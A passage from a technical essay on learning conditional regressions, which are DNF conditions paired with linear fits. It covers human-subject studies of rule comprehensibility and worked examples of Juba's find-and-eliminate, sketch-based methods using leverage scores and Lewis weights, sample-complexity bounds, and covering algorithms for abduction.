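To separate these explanations, the fourth experiment left out the guessing step and used only the two-feature model. Half of its 800 participants saw a warning that the unusual apartments had a strange combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among participants who saw no warning, those shown the coefficients were again less likely to correct the price. Participants who saw the warning corrected the price more, and seeing the coefficients no longer made a significant difference.

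So the guessing step can't be the whole explanation, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues favour information overload. But the warning may also have worked because the formula had made the high price more convincing. "Each bathroom is worth $350,000" sounds like a reason, and a reader may need a prompt to doubt it.

In a conditional regression, the condition could partly replace this warning. If a rule covered only apartments with no more bathrooms than bedrooms, it would make no prediction for the one-bedroom apartment. That would help only if the learned condition happened to include this restriction and readers checked the condition before using the formula.

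The researchers themselves used the visible coefficients to see that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they designed the test apartment to exploit this. An auditor who studies a rule in advance to find where it fails is in a similar position. The participants instead priced one apartment after another, so their results are weak evidence of how well an auditor would do.

### Plausible rules and checkable rules

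Experiments that seem to show people prefer longer rules mostly measure something other than the ability to check a rule. Fürnkranz and colleagues call a model more comprehensible if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it. For example, a model that always predicts the most common outcome is very easy to apply, but people rarely find it convincing.

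The questions about aliens and the guesses about the model's predictions test comprehensibility. Measuring how closely people follow the model's advice comes nearer to testing plausibility. To notice a mistake, people also need knowledge of the subject and a reason to use it. Someone can correctly work out the formula's price for the one-bedroom apartment, find it plausible and still be badly wrong about the actual price.

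Fürnkranz and colleagues collected 2,958 judgments from 390 people in five experiments, including 1,002 in the main test of rule length. Participants saw pairs of rules, one short and one long, that a computer had learned from data. In one pair, the short rule classified a mushroom as edible by its odour, and the long one by its gills, stalk, ring and spores. The two rules in a pair generally covered about the same number of cases with about the same accuracy. Participants said which rule was more plausible and how strongly they preferred it. The instructions told them they didn't need to check whether the rules were correct.

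The table shows how strongly the preferences correlated with length. A correlation of 1 would mean that plausibility always rose with length, and 0 would mean no relationship. The last column is for a second group, who first had to show that they understood the word "and".

| Subject | Rule pairs | Judgments in main test | Correlation | After the test of "and" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
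| Quality of life in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Traffic deaths | 80 | 408 | 0.05 | – |
| Films | 32 | 160 | −0.01 | – |

People preferred longer rules for mushrooms and cities, and had no clear preference for the other two subjects. The preference for cities disappeared in the second group. "And" is ambiguous in everyday English. If someone invites "friends and colleagues" to a party, most guests are probably one or the other. A reader who understands a rule this way will think that each added requirement lets more cases in, when it keeps cases out.

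The test also changed who took part, as the share of people who failed the entry quiz rose from 11 to 31 percent for cities and from 13 to 44 percent for mushrooms. The second group may therefore have been more careful. The failures are a concern for checking as well as for plausibility, because anyone who misreads "and" will be wrong about which patients a condition covers. A hospital could avoid this problem by writing "all of the following are true" above the literals of each term.

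These results are weaker than the number of judgments suggests. The analysis treats every judgment as separate evidence, but 84 people made the 250 judgments about mushrooms, all on the same ten pairs. The experiment also varied only the number of requirements joined by "and", the length of a single term. It therefore gives some reason to think a larger k can make a rule more convincing, but no evidence about g or s.

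Several things could explain a preference for long rules. "An animal with a trunk is an elephant" is enough to pick out elephants, but a list that also mentions tusks, big ears and thick grey skin gives a better picture of one. Fürnkranz and colleagues also point to a well-known error in judging probabilities. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice. In their experiment, 85 percent of people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. She can't be, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. An extra detail can make a description seem to fit better even though it is true of fewer people.

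Knowledge of the subject seems to matter too. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe an experiment by Allahyari and Lavesson in which 100 students rated larger models as easier to understand for data on labour agreements, which they were likely to know something about. For data on contact lenses, which they probably knew little about, they favoured smaller models. In a 1993 study by Kononenko, medical experts rejected rules from a decision tree as too short and preferred explanations that listed the weight of every attribute for and against a diagnosis. A hospital that introduces a rule with two-literal terms may face the same objection, even if the rule is easy to check.

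Adding literals just to win acceptance would be risky. Lage and colleagues cite a study by Bussone and colleagues of clinical software, in which very detailed explanations increased users' trust but also made them rely on the software too much. With short explanations or none, users relied on it less but also trusted it less.

Readers may also give too little weight to how many cases a rule covers. In another experiment, Fürnkranz and colleagues told people how many films each rule covered and what percentage of them it classified correctly. In one pair, a rule was right for 52 percent of 995 films, and a longer rule for 53 percent of 55 films. Across all the pairs, people tended to prefer the rule with the higher percentage (a correlation of 0.24), but the number of films had no detectable effect. Ignoring the number of films is a mistake because percentages from small samples are less reliable.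 A doctor could make the same mistake with the patient rule by trusting a term that has a low average error but covers only 30 patients.

### Layout and format

How a rule is laid out can matter as much as its length. In *Visualizing Rule Sets*, Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021) recruited 338 people to read a set of 18 rules about the risk of an invented disease. The rules used eight attributes, with at most three in each rule. One group saw the rules as ordinary lines of text. The other three saw a table with a column for each attribute and words, graphical symbols or both in the cells.

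One task was to find the rules that matched a person, for example someone with high calcium, and give the most common prediction among those rules. People took just over 40 seconds with plain text and 18 to 19 seconds less with any of the tables. The other task was to find the most common value of an attribute among the rules that predicted high risk. This took about 40 seconds with plain text and 7 to 11 seconds less with the tables. Accuracy was high throughout, and the table groups differed from the plain text group by at most three percentage points.

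On the first task, the columns saved about twice as much time as cutting a list from ten lines to two did in the experiment by Lage and colleagues, though the comparison is rough because the tasks were different. Columns help when the same attributes appear in many rules. They would do little for the patient rule, in which each of the six attributes appears only once, but they could make a condition with twenty terms and eight attributes much easier to search.

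Other comparisons of formats give mixed results. In the experiment by Huysmans and colleagues, people did better with decision tables than with trees or lists of rules. Yuan and colleagues describe a 1992 study in which trees worked better than tables for following investment strategies, and a 1986 study in which structured text worked better than either for finding the conditions that lead to a given action. The best format probably depends on the question the reader has to answer.

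Lage and colleagues cite an experiment in which Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec compared independent rules with "if, else if" lists, where a rule applies only when all the earlier ones fail. People described the models' decision boundaries faster and more accurately with the independent rules. This result is directly relevant to DNFs, whose terms are independent in the same way.

People's favourite format may also be one that predicts badly. Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, presented models of loan default and online fraud in four forms, each with the same features:

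- a formula that multiplies powers of the features
- a sentence that lists which features have to be high or low
- a scorecard that gives points for each condition a case meets
- a tally that counts how many conditions a case meets

For every form, at least 92 percent of the 36 respondents' answers correctly identified how a feature affected the prediction. On average, respondents rated the formula the hardest to understand. For practical use, those who worked in finance or risk picked the sentence 57 percent of the time, while AI researchers picked the scorecard or the tally 72 percent of the time.

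Lumadjeng and colleagues hadn't told the respondents how well each form predicted. On the loan data, they measured how well each form singled out the loans that defaulted, on a scale where a perfect model scores 1 and random guessing about 0.1. The formula scored 0.89, the sentence 0.64, the scorecard 0.33 and the tally 0.30. Most of the drop in score came from turning measurements into yes/no conditions at the median. With so few respondents, the split between professions may not hold elsewhere, but the difference between the forms people liked and the forms that predicted well is a good reason to show accuracy figures next to any rule that people have to choose.

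### A condition and a regression together

None of these experiments gave people a condition and a regression together. Lage and colleagues tested lists of rules that assign a category, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested a regression that applies to every apartment. A scorecard combines yes/no conditions with weights, but it produces a score for everyone and never marks a case as outside its scope.

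The separate results can't be added up, because each part of a rule may affect how people read the other. If two visible coefficients can distract people from an odd combination of rooms, as the apartment experiments suggest, they might also distract a doctor from checking whether the patient satisfies the condition. But a doctor who checks the condition first has to look closely at the patient's facts before seeing a number, and people in the third apartment experiment noticed more when they worked in that order.

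An experiment on the whole rule would need to include patients like the 45-year-old city dweller, whom the condition excludes but for whom the formula still gives 6 percent. The researchers could then count how many readers accept that number and test whether fewer do when the condition has three terms instead of thirty.

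## How can the condition and the regression be found together?

The difficulty, as Hainline and colleagues point out, is that the learner starts with neither the condition nor the regression. Either is easy to find once you have the other. A hospital that knew which patients belong to the group could fit a regression to their records in the usual way. If it knew the regression instead, it could mark each patient as well or badly fitted, and look for a condition that covers many of the well-fitted patients and few of the badly fitted ones.

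An example with five invented patients is enough to show the problem. The only attributes are "over 60" (x₁) and "city dweller" (x₂), and the only feature is a radiation dose.

| Patient | Over 60 | City dweller | Dose y | Risk z | Error of one fit to all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | 1 | 2.1 | 0.35 |
| B | yes | yes | 2 | 3.9 | 0.41 |
| C | yes | no | 3 | 6.1 | 0.86 |
| D | no | yes | 1 | 5 | 3.25 |
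| E | no | no | 2 | 0 | 3.49 |

For the three patients over 60, the risk is within 0.1 of twice the dose. A least-squares regression on all five patients has a coefficient of 1.75 and doesn't predict anyone's risk to within 0.1. So a learner that first fits all the patients and then looks for those the regression fits well finds none. A looser tolerance would solve the problem here, but not when most of the population lies outside the group, as in the patient rule.

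Trying every condition is infeasible, because the hospital's 4,900 two-literal terms allow 2^4,900 selections. But Juba showed that it is enough to try a finite list of candidate regressions, even though a coefficient can be any real number. The algorithm, called find-and-eliminate, looks for a condition to go with each candidate and stops when it finds one that covers enough cases.

### Why a few cases determine the best fit

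Suppose for a moment that the learner did know the group, and also which s features to use. In Juba's version of the task the regression has to be within ε for every covered case, so the best fit is the one with the smallest worst error. Finding it is a linear program, which means minimising a linear quantity under linear constraints. The quantity is the worst error ε′, and the constraints are

$$-\epsilon' \le \langle a,y\rangle - z \le \epsilon' \quad\text{for every case in the group.}$$

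The s coefficients and ε′ make s+1 unknowns. The values that satisfy all the constraints form a region with flat sides, and ε′ is smallest at one of its corners. Just as two lines fix a corner in the plane and three planes fix one in space, s+1 constraints that hold with equality fix a corner here. Each equality belongs to one case and has a sign that shows whether the prediction is too high or too low by exactly ε′. So s+1 cases and their signs determine the best fit to the whole group, however large it is.

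With one feature you can draw this. Put the coefficient a on the horizontal axis and the error on the vertical one. Each patient then gives a V-shaped graph that touches zero where a fits that patient exactly. The worst error in the group follows whichever V is highest, and it is smallest where a rising line meets a falling one. For patients A, B and C, the rising line for B meets the falling line for C:

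$$2a-3.9=\epsilon', \qquad 3a-6.1=-\epsilon'.$$

Adding the equations gives 5a = 10, so a = 2 and ε′ = 0.1. The prediction for patient A is also off by exactly 0.1, so using A and B with opposite signs gives the same answer.

The learner doesn't know which cases are in the group, but it can try every choice of s features, s+1 cases and s+1 signs from the whole sample. One of these choices gives the best fit to the group. The others do no harm because the algorithm tests each candidate before accepting one.

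Five patients make ten pairs, and each pair has four sign patterns, so there are 40 systems of equations to solve. Half are redundant, since reversing both signs only reverses the sign of ε′. Two of the other 20 have no solution. Four have an error of at most 0.1, and three of these give a = 2 while the fourth gives a = 2.05. Every solution that involves D or E has an error of at least 1.4, so it fails when ε is set to 0.1.

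### Deleting terms

For each candidate regression, the algorithm starts with a condition that contains every possible term. Then, for each case in the sample where the regression is off by more than ε, it deletes every term that is true for that case, because keeping any of them would make the condition cover a badly fitted case.

With k = 1 the possible terms are "over 60", "not over 60", "city dweller" and "not a city dweller". For a = 2 and ε = 0.1, elimination works as follows:

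- Patients A, B and C have errors of 0.1, so they delete nothing.
- Patient D has an error of 3, which deletes "not over 60" and "city dweller".
- Patient E has an error of 4, which deletes "not a city dweller".

The only term left is "over 60", or x₁, and it covers three of the five patients.

The candidate a = 2.05 comes from A and C with opposite signs. It fits those two patients to within 0.05, better than a = 2 does, but it is off by 0.2 for patient B. The algorithm therefore deletes "over 60" and "city dweller" because of B, and the other two terms because of D and E, leaving no terms. If ε were 0.2, this candidate would also lead to "over 60", and the algorithm would return whichever of the two candidates it tried first.

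The algorithm accepts a condition that covers more than (1−γ/2)μm of the m cases. With μ = 0.6 and γ = 0.1, the condition must cover more than 2.85 of the five patients, so three are enough. If no candidate passes, the algorithm reports that no suitable rule exists. Juba also describes two variants. One checks the entire list and returns the rule that covers the most cases. The other returns every rule that passes, which would be useful if several groups had their own regressions.

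Elimination can return a longer condition than necessary. Juba's algorithm uses terms of exactly k literals, so with k = 2 it would return "over 60 and a city dweller, or over 60 and not a city dweller". This covers the same three patients as "over 60", but with four literals instead of one. The algorithm also keeps terms that are true for nobody in the sample, because no case can rule them out.

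### What the algorithm guarantees

Suppose that a good rule exists, with condition c\* and coefficients a\*, as the learning task assumes. Juba's theorem says that find-and-eliminate then meets the task's two bounds, on coverage and on fit, with probability at least 1−δ if the number of examples is

$$m = O\!\left(\frac{1}{\mu\gamma}\Big(s\log s + s\log d + n^k + \log\frac1\delta\Big)\right),$$

where O(·) hides a constant factor and γ is the tolerance in both bounds.

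The first half of the proof shows that the algorithm returns a rule. A large enough sample contains at least (1−γ/2)μm cases that satisfy c\*. Unless it has already accepted another rule, the algorithm eventually tries the s+1 cases and signs that determine the best fit to these cases. The worst error of this fit is at most ε, because a\* achieves ε. The algorithm therefore deletes no term of c\*, since every case such a term covers is fitted to within ε. The remaining condition includes every term of c\*, so it covers at least as many cases as c\* and passes the test.

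The second half shows that any rule the algorithm returns will also work on new cases, whether or not it came from the right s+1 examples. Such a rule covers no badly fitted case in the sample. If a fixed rule would cover and badly fit a random new case with probability above μγ/2, the chance that m examples include no such case is at most (1−μγ/2)^m. Multiplying this bound by the number of possible rules limits the chance that any bad rule covers no badly fitted case in the sample.

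The number of possible conditions is 2 to the power of the number of terms, and the logarithm of this number gives the n^k in the bound. There are infinitely many regressions, so Juba instead uses their VC dimension, a standard measure of how many ways a class of rules can split a sample. This adds s log s + s log d to the bound. Dividing μγ/2 by the coverage gives the share of covered cases that the rule fits badly. For γ = 0.1, this is about 5.5 percent, below the 10 percent allowed.

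For the hospital, with μ = 0.12, γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the counting argument requires about 570,000 patients just to cover the possible selections of 4,900 terms. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the hospital's sample has only 1,000 patients. The regression adds little to this requirement, because s log s + s log d is about 7 here, while n^k is 2,500.

The algorithm may need even more examples than this. The proof requires the observed coverage to be within a factor of about 1−γ/2 of the true coverage, and Juba states that a number of examples proportional to 1/(μγ) ensures this. The Chernoff bound, the standard inequality for such counts, gives 1/(μγ²) instead. Xingyu Niu and Jinyi Zhang use this larger number in their lecture notes on Juba's paper for a 2017 Columbia University course. Replacing γ with γ² throughout the formula is safer, and it means ten times as many examples when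 γ = 0.1. The algorithm still runs in polynomial time for fixed s and k, since it solves on the order of d^s × m^(s+1) systems, but this number grows quickly with s.

### What one bad record does

Suppose the hospital adds patient F, who is over 60, lives outside the city and received a dose of 2, but whose risk was mistyped as 9. The regression with a = 2 is off by 5 for this patient, so the method deletes "over 60" and no condition is left.

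Raising ε doesn't solve the problem. The smallest tolerance at which all four patients over 60 count as well fitted is 2.96, with a coefficient of 3.02. Patient D also counts as well fitted at that tolerance, so the algorithm keeps "city dweller" too and returns "over 60 or a city dweller". That condition covers five of the six patients, and the coefficient is about 50 percent too high.

Average error is less sensitive to a single record than the worst error is. Researchers usually write the loss as the average of |error|^p, where p = 1 gives absolute error, p = 2 gives squared error, and an infinite p corresponds to the worst error. For the four patients over 60, the best coefficient is 2.03 for absolute error, 2.57 for squared error and 3.02 for the worst error. Without the typing error, it would be close to 2 in all three cases.

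Juba also gave a simple algorithm for average squared error, which fits a separate regression to the cases that satisfy each term. It returns the term that covers the most cases among those with a small enough total error. This avoids the circularity, because each term is a known group. But the algorithm returns only one term, which may cover very little of the population if the target condition has many. In the worst case for the hospital, coverage of 0.12 is spread over 4,900 terms, and the returned term covers about one patient in 40,000. The average error may also be larger than the target by a factor of order n^k. Juba called the method weak and left finding a better one as a challenge.

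### A few weighted cases in place of the group

To meet this challenge, Hainline and colleagues needed a finite list of candidates for average error. The corner argument doesn't carry over directly, but it has a counterpart for absolute error, where some best fit passes exactly through s of the group's cases, as the fit with a coefficient of 2.03 passes through patient C. A least-squares fit usually passes through none of the cases and depends on every case in the group.

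A small set of cases with suitable weights can have nearly the same loss as the whole group for every choice of coefficients at once. If you minimise the loss on this small set, you also come close to minimising it on the group. Hainline and colleagues call such a set a sketch.

An example shows why the weights matter. In a group of 100 patients whose risk is exactly proportional to their dose, one patient received 10 millisieverts and the other 99 received 1 each. If the coefficient is wrong, the error for the high-dose patient is ten times as large as for any other patient, and the squared error is 100 times as large. The high-dose patient therefore accounts for 100/199, or about half, of the total squared error. A random sample of ten patients misses this patient nine times out of ten, and then underestimates the group's total by about half. But two patients are enough if you count the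 high-dose patient once and any one of the others 99 times, because their weighted squared error equals the group's total for every coefficient.

The fraction 100/199 is the patient's leverage score. Padmanabhan (2026), in *Computing Lewis Weights to High Precision by Fixed-Point Iteration*, explains this score as the largest share of a sum of squares that one row of a table can contribute. Here each row holds a case's s features and its outcome, so it has t = s+1 entries. One way to get a sketch is to draw cases at random with probabilities proportional to their leverage scores, then weight each drawn case to offset its chance of being drawn. About t log t cases are enough for a fixed accuracy.

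Batson, Spielman and Srivastava removed the logarithm. In *Twice-Ramanujan Sparsifiers* (2008) they wanted to replace a large network with one that has far fewer connections but similar properties, and they proved a general theorem about vectors on the way. Applied to a table with t columns, it says that for any c > 1 you can choose at most ct rows and weight them so that, for every choice of coefficients, the weighted total of squared errors is at least the full total and at most

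$$\left(\frac{\sqrt c+1}{\sqrt c-1}\right)^2$$

times as large. With two features, t = 3. Choosing c = 4 gives 12 patients and a factor of 9, and c = 100 gives 300 patients and a factor of about 1.5. The size of the group doesn't appear in the formula, so the same number of patients can stand for 1,000 or for a million.

In their proof, Batson and colleagues build the set one vector at a time. At each step, some directions (combinations of coefficients) are better represented than others. They place one barrier below the least represented direction and another above the most represented one, and raise each by a fixed amount at every step. They show that some vector, with the right weight, can always be added without any direction crossing a barrier. After ct steps, the ratio between the two barriers is the factor in the formula.

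Leverage scores are less suitable for losses other than squared error, as Cohen and Peng (2014) explain in *$\ell_p$ Row Sampling by Lewis Weights*. If you replace a case with two copies of half the size, its total absolute error stays the same but its total squared error halves, so a score based on squares would depend on how the data was divided. The mathematician D. Lewis's 1978 solution is to split each case into as many pieces as it takes to make all the pieces equally important. The number of pieces, which need not be an integer, is the case's Lewis weight.

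This definition is circular too, because the importance of one piece depends on how all the other cases are split. In symbols, if A is the table, τᵢ is the leverage score of row i and W is the diagonal matrix of the weights, then

$$w_i=\tau_i\!\left(W^{1/2-1/p}A\right).$$

For p below 4, Cohen and Peng find the weights by starting with each at 1 and repeatedly recomputing them from leverage scores. Padmanabhan proves that repeatedly applying the formula itself works for every p above 2.

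The table shows how many cases a sketch needs for the p-th root of its loss to be within a factor of 1±γ of the p-th root of the group's loss. It omits constant factors, and γ here is the accuracy of the sketch, not the tolerance in Juba's theorem.

| Loss | Cases in the sketch |
|---|---|
| absolute error, p = 1 | t log t / γ² |
| 1 < p < 2 | t log(t/γ) (log log(t/γ))² / γ² |
| squared error, p = 2 | t / γ² |
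| p > 2 | t^(p/2) log t · log(1/γ) / γ⁵ |

### Trying every sketch

Computing leverage scores or Lewis weights for the group requires knowing who is in it. Hainline and colleagues don't compute them. Their algorithm tries every possible sketch, so they only need to know that a good one exists. These techniques, known as sparsification, normally speed up calculations on known data. Here they keep the list of candidates finite and, for small s, manageable.

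The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Choose s features, r cases (with r taken from the table) and a weight for each case.
2. Find the coefficients that minimise the weighted loss on these r cases.
3. Compute the loss of this regression on every case in the sample, and search for a condition with coverage of about μ and a low average loss.
4. Return the rule if its average loss is low enough, and otherwise go on to the next choice.

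A weight could be any positive number, so the algorithm needs a finite set of weights to try. Rounding each weight to the nearest power of 1+γ changes the sketch's loss only slightly, and the algorithm can drop very small weights. Hainline and colleagues also argue that no weight needs to exceed a limit that depends only on s and γ, but this limit seems too strict. In the dose example, the weights of the low-dose patients must add up to about 99, and in a similar group of a million patients they would have to add up to about a million. Allowing larger weights should fix the argument without adding much computation, because the number of powers to try grows only with the logarithm of the largest weight.

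A good condition may now cover a few badly fitted cases, so the third step has to balance each term's loss against its coverage instead of simply deleting terms. With a suitable search, the learned condition covers nearly a fraction μ of the population, while Juba's weak algorithm guaranteed only about μ/n^k. The loss can still exceed the target, but by a factor of roughly n^(k/2) instead of n^k.

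In the 2019 version of their paper, Hainline and colleagues compared this algorithm with find-and-eliminate on three artificial data sets of 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 cases. A quarter of the cases satisfied a hidden 2-DNF, and their outcomes followed a regression on two features, plus a little noise. The other outcomes were pure noise. Both algorithms found the hidden condition in the smallest set.

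In the two larger sets, the researchers also replaced 5 percent of all outcomes with more widely scattered random values. The average-error algorithm still found the condition. Find-and-eliminate returned an empty condition for ε below 3.3, and at 3.8 its condition covered 97 percent of the 5,000 cases and almost all of the 10,000. Between those values, it found conditions of about the right size, but on average only 35 to 40 percent of the cases they covered belonged to the hidden group. Patient F has the same effect in the small example. In their 2018 preprint, Hainline and colleagues had tested a set of 5,000 cases without the extra noise, and the two algorithms did about equally well, finding 11 and 10 of the 16 hidden terms.

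These tests used a much simplified algorithm, with equal weights, candidates drawn from only 100 cases, and the accuracy γ set to 1. With γ = 1, the formula in the table gives three cases per sketch, and the theory guarantees almost nothing. Hainline and colleagues justify the equal weights by noting that leverage scores are small in this kind of data, and in most natural data. The results suggest that the list can be much shorter than the theory requires when the data contain such a group and no case is as unusual as the high-dose patient.

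### Methods that don't describe the group

The idea of fitting a model to a few cases and then checking it against the rest is older than conditional regression. In 1981 Martin Fischler and Robert Bolles published RANSAC (random sample consensus), which draws a few points at random, fits a line to them and counts how many other points lie close to it. After many draws, it keeps the line with the most points nearby.

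RANSAC works well in two or three dimensions, but as Juba notes, a fit in d dimensions needs d points that are all in the group. If the group is 12 percent of the population, two random points are both in it 1.4 percent of the time, but 20 random points are all in it less than once in a quintillion draws. Find-and-eliminate avoids this problem by choosing s features first, so it needs only s+1 cases from the group.

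RANSAC also counts every point near the line, whatever its attributes. If a seventh patient under 60 had a dose of 1 and a risk of 2, RANSAC would count this patient as support for a = 2. Find-and-eliminate with k = 1 would leave the patient out, because any term that covers this patient also covers D or E. RANSAC outputs a line and the past cases near it, and a doctor can't use either to decide whether the line applies to the next patient.

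When the good data may be a minority, which most robust statistics rules out, several lines may fit equally large groups of points, and the data don't show which line is wanted. *Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments* (2025) makes the same point about outliers that imitate legitimate data, and concludes that the learner has to return a list. It aims for a list whose length is proportional to 1/α, where α is the fraction of good data. If 12 percent of the data is good, that is a constant times about eight candidates. The lists in find-and-eliminate and in the sketch method are far longer, and the search for a condition reduces them to one candidate.

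A short list also requires stronger assumptions. According to *List-Decodable Linear Regression* (2019), which gives the first efficient algorithm for the task, recovery is possible only if the features of the good data are "anti-concentrated", meaning roughly that they don't cluster on a flat slice of the space. Neither Juba nor Hainline and colleagues need this assumption, because they look for a rule with low error rather than the true coefficients.

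Someone with a short list still has to choose one regression from it. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for List-Decodable Linear Regression* (2021) suggests using a small set of trusted data, too small to learn from directly but large enough to show which candidate agrees with it. For the hospital, data from a few patients known to belong to the group could identify the right regression, but wouldn't show which other patients belong.

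With a mixture of regressions, users generally assign each past case to the line with the smallest residual, the gap between the line's prediction and the outcome. A new patient has no outcome yet, so there are no residuals to compare. Hainline and colleagues add that a mixture may contain no line close to the one that fits a particular group, because the mixture only has to account for most of the data. It could easily lack such a line for a group that makes up 2 percent of the data.

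These methods can still supply candidate regressions. Hainline and colleagues observe that any algorithm that lists regressions for unknown parts of the data can be combined with a search for conditions. Juba and Liang also produce candidate regressions first, by a different method, and then use a greedy algorithm to build a condition for each.

The condition search needs recorded attributes that separate the group from everyone else. If the real difference between two kinds of patient is a gene that nobody tested, fitting a mixture may still reveal two lines. A conditional regression would find a rule only if some combination of the recorded attributes happened to pick out one of the two kinds.

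## What does a bound on the number of terms buy?

The hospital's 5,000 possible terms allow 2^5,000 selections, a number with 1,506 digits, but only about 2.6 × 10^13 of these have four terms or fewer. With fewer conditions to choose from, the hospital needs data from far fewer patients, and a simple algorithm can guarantee a much lower loss. But the condition the algorithm finds may have several times as many terms as the best one.

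### Fewer conditions, fewer examples

When there are many conditions to choose from, a bad one may fit the sample by luck. The counting argument for find-and-eliminate limits this risk. With μ = 0.12 and γ = 0.1, so that μγ/2 = 0.006, the risk from N possible conditions stays below δ if the hospital has roughly

$$m \ge \frac{1}{0.006}\Big(\ln N+\ln\frac1\delta\Big)$$

patients. The textbook chapter *Occam's Razor*, by Michael Kearns and Umesh Vazirani, proves the general version of this bound. The logarithm appears because each additional patient multiplies the chance of being fooled by the same factor, so squaring the number of conditions only doubles ln N.

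The natural logarithm of 2^5,000 is about 3,466, and that of 2.6 × 10^13 is about 31. With δ = 0.05, the hospital therefore needs about 580,000 patients if the condition can have any number of terms, and about 5,600 if it can have at most four. Allowing a fifth term would add about 7 to the logarithm, which means about 1,150 more patients. The limit matters more when there are many attributes. If the hospital recorded 100 attributes instead of 50, the logarithm would rise from 3,466 to about 13,900 without a limit, but only from 31 to 36 with a limit of four terms.

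The larger requirement isn't just a result of crude counting, because Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues, in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, prove a lower bound for ordinary learning from examples that matches the known upper bound for k-DNFs up to a constant factor. You can see why from the 1,225 possible patients who have exactly two of the fifty attributes. For any subset of these patients, some 2-DNF covers that subset and none of the others. So if the group could be any 2-DNF, and you know which of 1,000 such patients belong to it, you still can't infer anything about the other 225. If the 2-DNF is limited to four terms, many of these subsets are impossible.

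For a general formula, note that each of the k places in a term can hold one of 2n literals or stay empty. That allows at most (2n+1)^k terms and (2n+1)^(gk) conditions with g terms, so ln N is at most gk ln(2n+1). Juba and Li credit David Haussler with the resulting bound from 1988, which says that

$$O\!\left(\frac{gk}{\epsilon}\log\frac n\delta\right)$$

examples are enough to learn a g-term k-DNF when some condition fits perfectly. Here ε is the error rate the learner accepts on new cases. Without a limit on g, the corresponding bound grows with n^k.

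This guarantee holds for every short condition at once, so it doesn't matter how a condition was found. Haussler (1986) makes this point in *Quantifying the inductive bias in concept learning* about rules that consist of a single "and". A short enough rule that agrees with a large enough sample is probably accurate. A doctor could therefore choose, from several short conditions that fit the records, the one that makes the most medical sense, without weakening the guarantee.

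### Searching when no condition is perfect

These counts apply when the best condition covers no badly fitted case. If it covers a few, the condition search must use the average loss under each candidate regression.

Juba introduced a yes/no version of this search in *Learning Abductive Reasoning Using Random Examples* (2016), as a model of abduction, which means inferring a plausible explanation. If a car's engine doesn't run, a good explanation is "there is no petrol, or nobody has turned the key". A comet hitting the car would also explain it, but comets hit so few cars that the minimum coverage rules this explanation out. In Juba's version, an example is either good or bad, depending on whether the thing to explain happened. Hainline and colleagues allow any loss between 0 and some maximum b, which is what a regression needs.

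Tolerant elimination, Juba's method for data with exceptions, tests each term separately. If the best condition covers μm of the m examples with an average loss of ε, its total loss is εμm. Losses are never negative, so none of its terms can have a total loss above εμm. The method keeps every term whose total loss is at most εμm. The resulting condition includes all the terms of the best one, so it covers at least μm examples.

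But the learned condition may also include thousands of other terms. Each can add a loss of up to εμm, so with 5,000 terms the average loss may be up to 5,000 times ε. In general the factor is of order n^k. If the best condition has an average loss of 2 percentage points, the hospital is guaranteed only an average loss of at most 10,000 points. This guarantee is useless, because a prediction of a risk between 0 and 100 percent can be off by at most 100 points.

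**Red-blue covering.** Zhang, Mathew and Juba (2017), in *An Improved Algorithm for Learning to Perform Exception-Tolerant Abduction*, reduced this factor to about the square root, n^(k/2). They adapted an algorithm by David Peleg for a problem with red and blue points, in which the aim is to choose sets that cover the blue points and as few red ones as possible. Here every example gives a blue point, every bad example also gives a red one, and each term is a set. The algorithm covers a μ fraction of the blue points and tries to keep the ratio of red to blue low:

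1. Set a limit X and discard every term that covers more than X bad examples.
2. Ignore, for now, any bad example that more than Y of the remaining terms cover.
3. Repeatedly add the term with the fewest bad examples per newly covered example, until the coverage is high enough.
4. Count all the bad examples again, including those ignored in step 2, to get the true error rate.

The algorithm repeats this for every possible X and returns the best result. Zhang and colleagues explain step 2 by saying that the final condition will probably cover such common bad examples anyway, so there is little point in penalising a term for them.

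The square root comes from choosing Y to balance two kinds of error. Suppose there are N terms and the best condition covers R bad examples. For a suitable X no larger than R, the terms that survive step 1 cover at most NR bad examples, counting repeats. At most NR/Y examples are therefore common enough to ignore, which limits the first error. Step 3 may count each of the others up to Y times, and the greedy choice adds a factor H(μm), where H(i) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/i is close to the logarithm of i. The second error is therefore at most about Y × H(μm) × R. The two bounds are equal when Y is the square root of N/H(μm), and each is then R times the square root of N × H(μm).

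Zhang and colleagues also compared the two methods on artificial data. In one test, a hidden DNF determined which examples were good, and the researchers then reversed 5 percent of the labels. Both methods had error rates of about 6 percent on new data, close to the best possible. In the other test, an example was good if a random weighted sum of its attributes was at least zero, which no DNF with short terms can describe well. Tolerant elimination had an error rate of about 50 percent, no better than a condition that covers every example. The covering algorithm did much better, especially at low coverage. A simple baseline that adds terms in order of their error rates until it reaches the target coverage also did much better, though generally slightly worse than the covering algorithm.

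Tolerant elimination fails in the second test because many terms have similar error rates. Depending on how strict the limit is, the method excludes nearly all of them or admits nearly all, so it can't choose a few that work well together. Juba and Li report a similar result from a real task, in which Qi and colleagues looked for rules to explain why software had flagged webcam images as unusual. Tolerant elimination failed completely, while the covering algorithm performed about as well as a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees.

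### Covering the group with a few good terms

Neither guarantee improves if the best condition is short. Juba, Li and Miller (2018), in *Learning Abduction under Partial Observability*, found that a simpler algorithm gives a much better one when a condition with few terms exists:

1. Discard every term with a total loss above εμm.
2. Among the remaining terms, add the one that covers the most examples not yet covered.
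3. Repeat step 2 until the condition covers μm examples.

The first step is the test from tolerant elimination, so it discards none of the g terms in the best condition. Unlike tolerant elimination, the algorithm then keeps only as many terms as it needs.

To bound that number, suppose the condition has covered μm − j examples so far and still has to cover j more. The g terms of the best condition together cover at least μm examples, so adding all of them would cover at least j new ones. At least one of the g terms therefore covers j/g or more new examples. The algorithm adds the term that covers the most new examples, so its choice also covers at least j/g.

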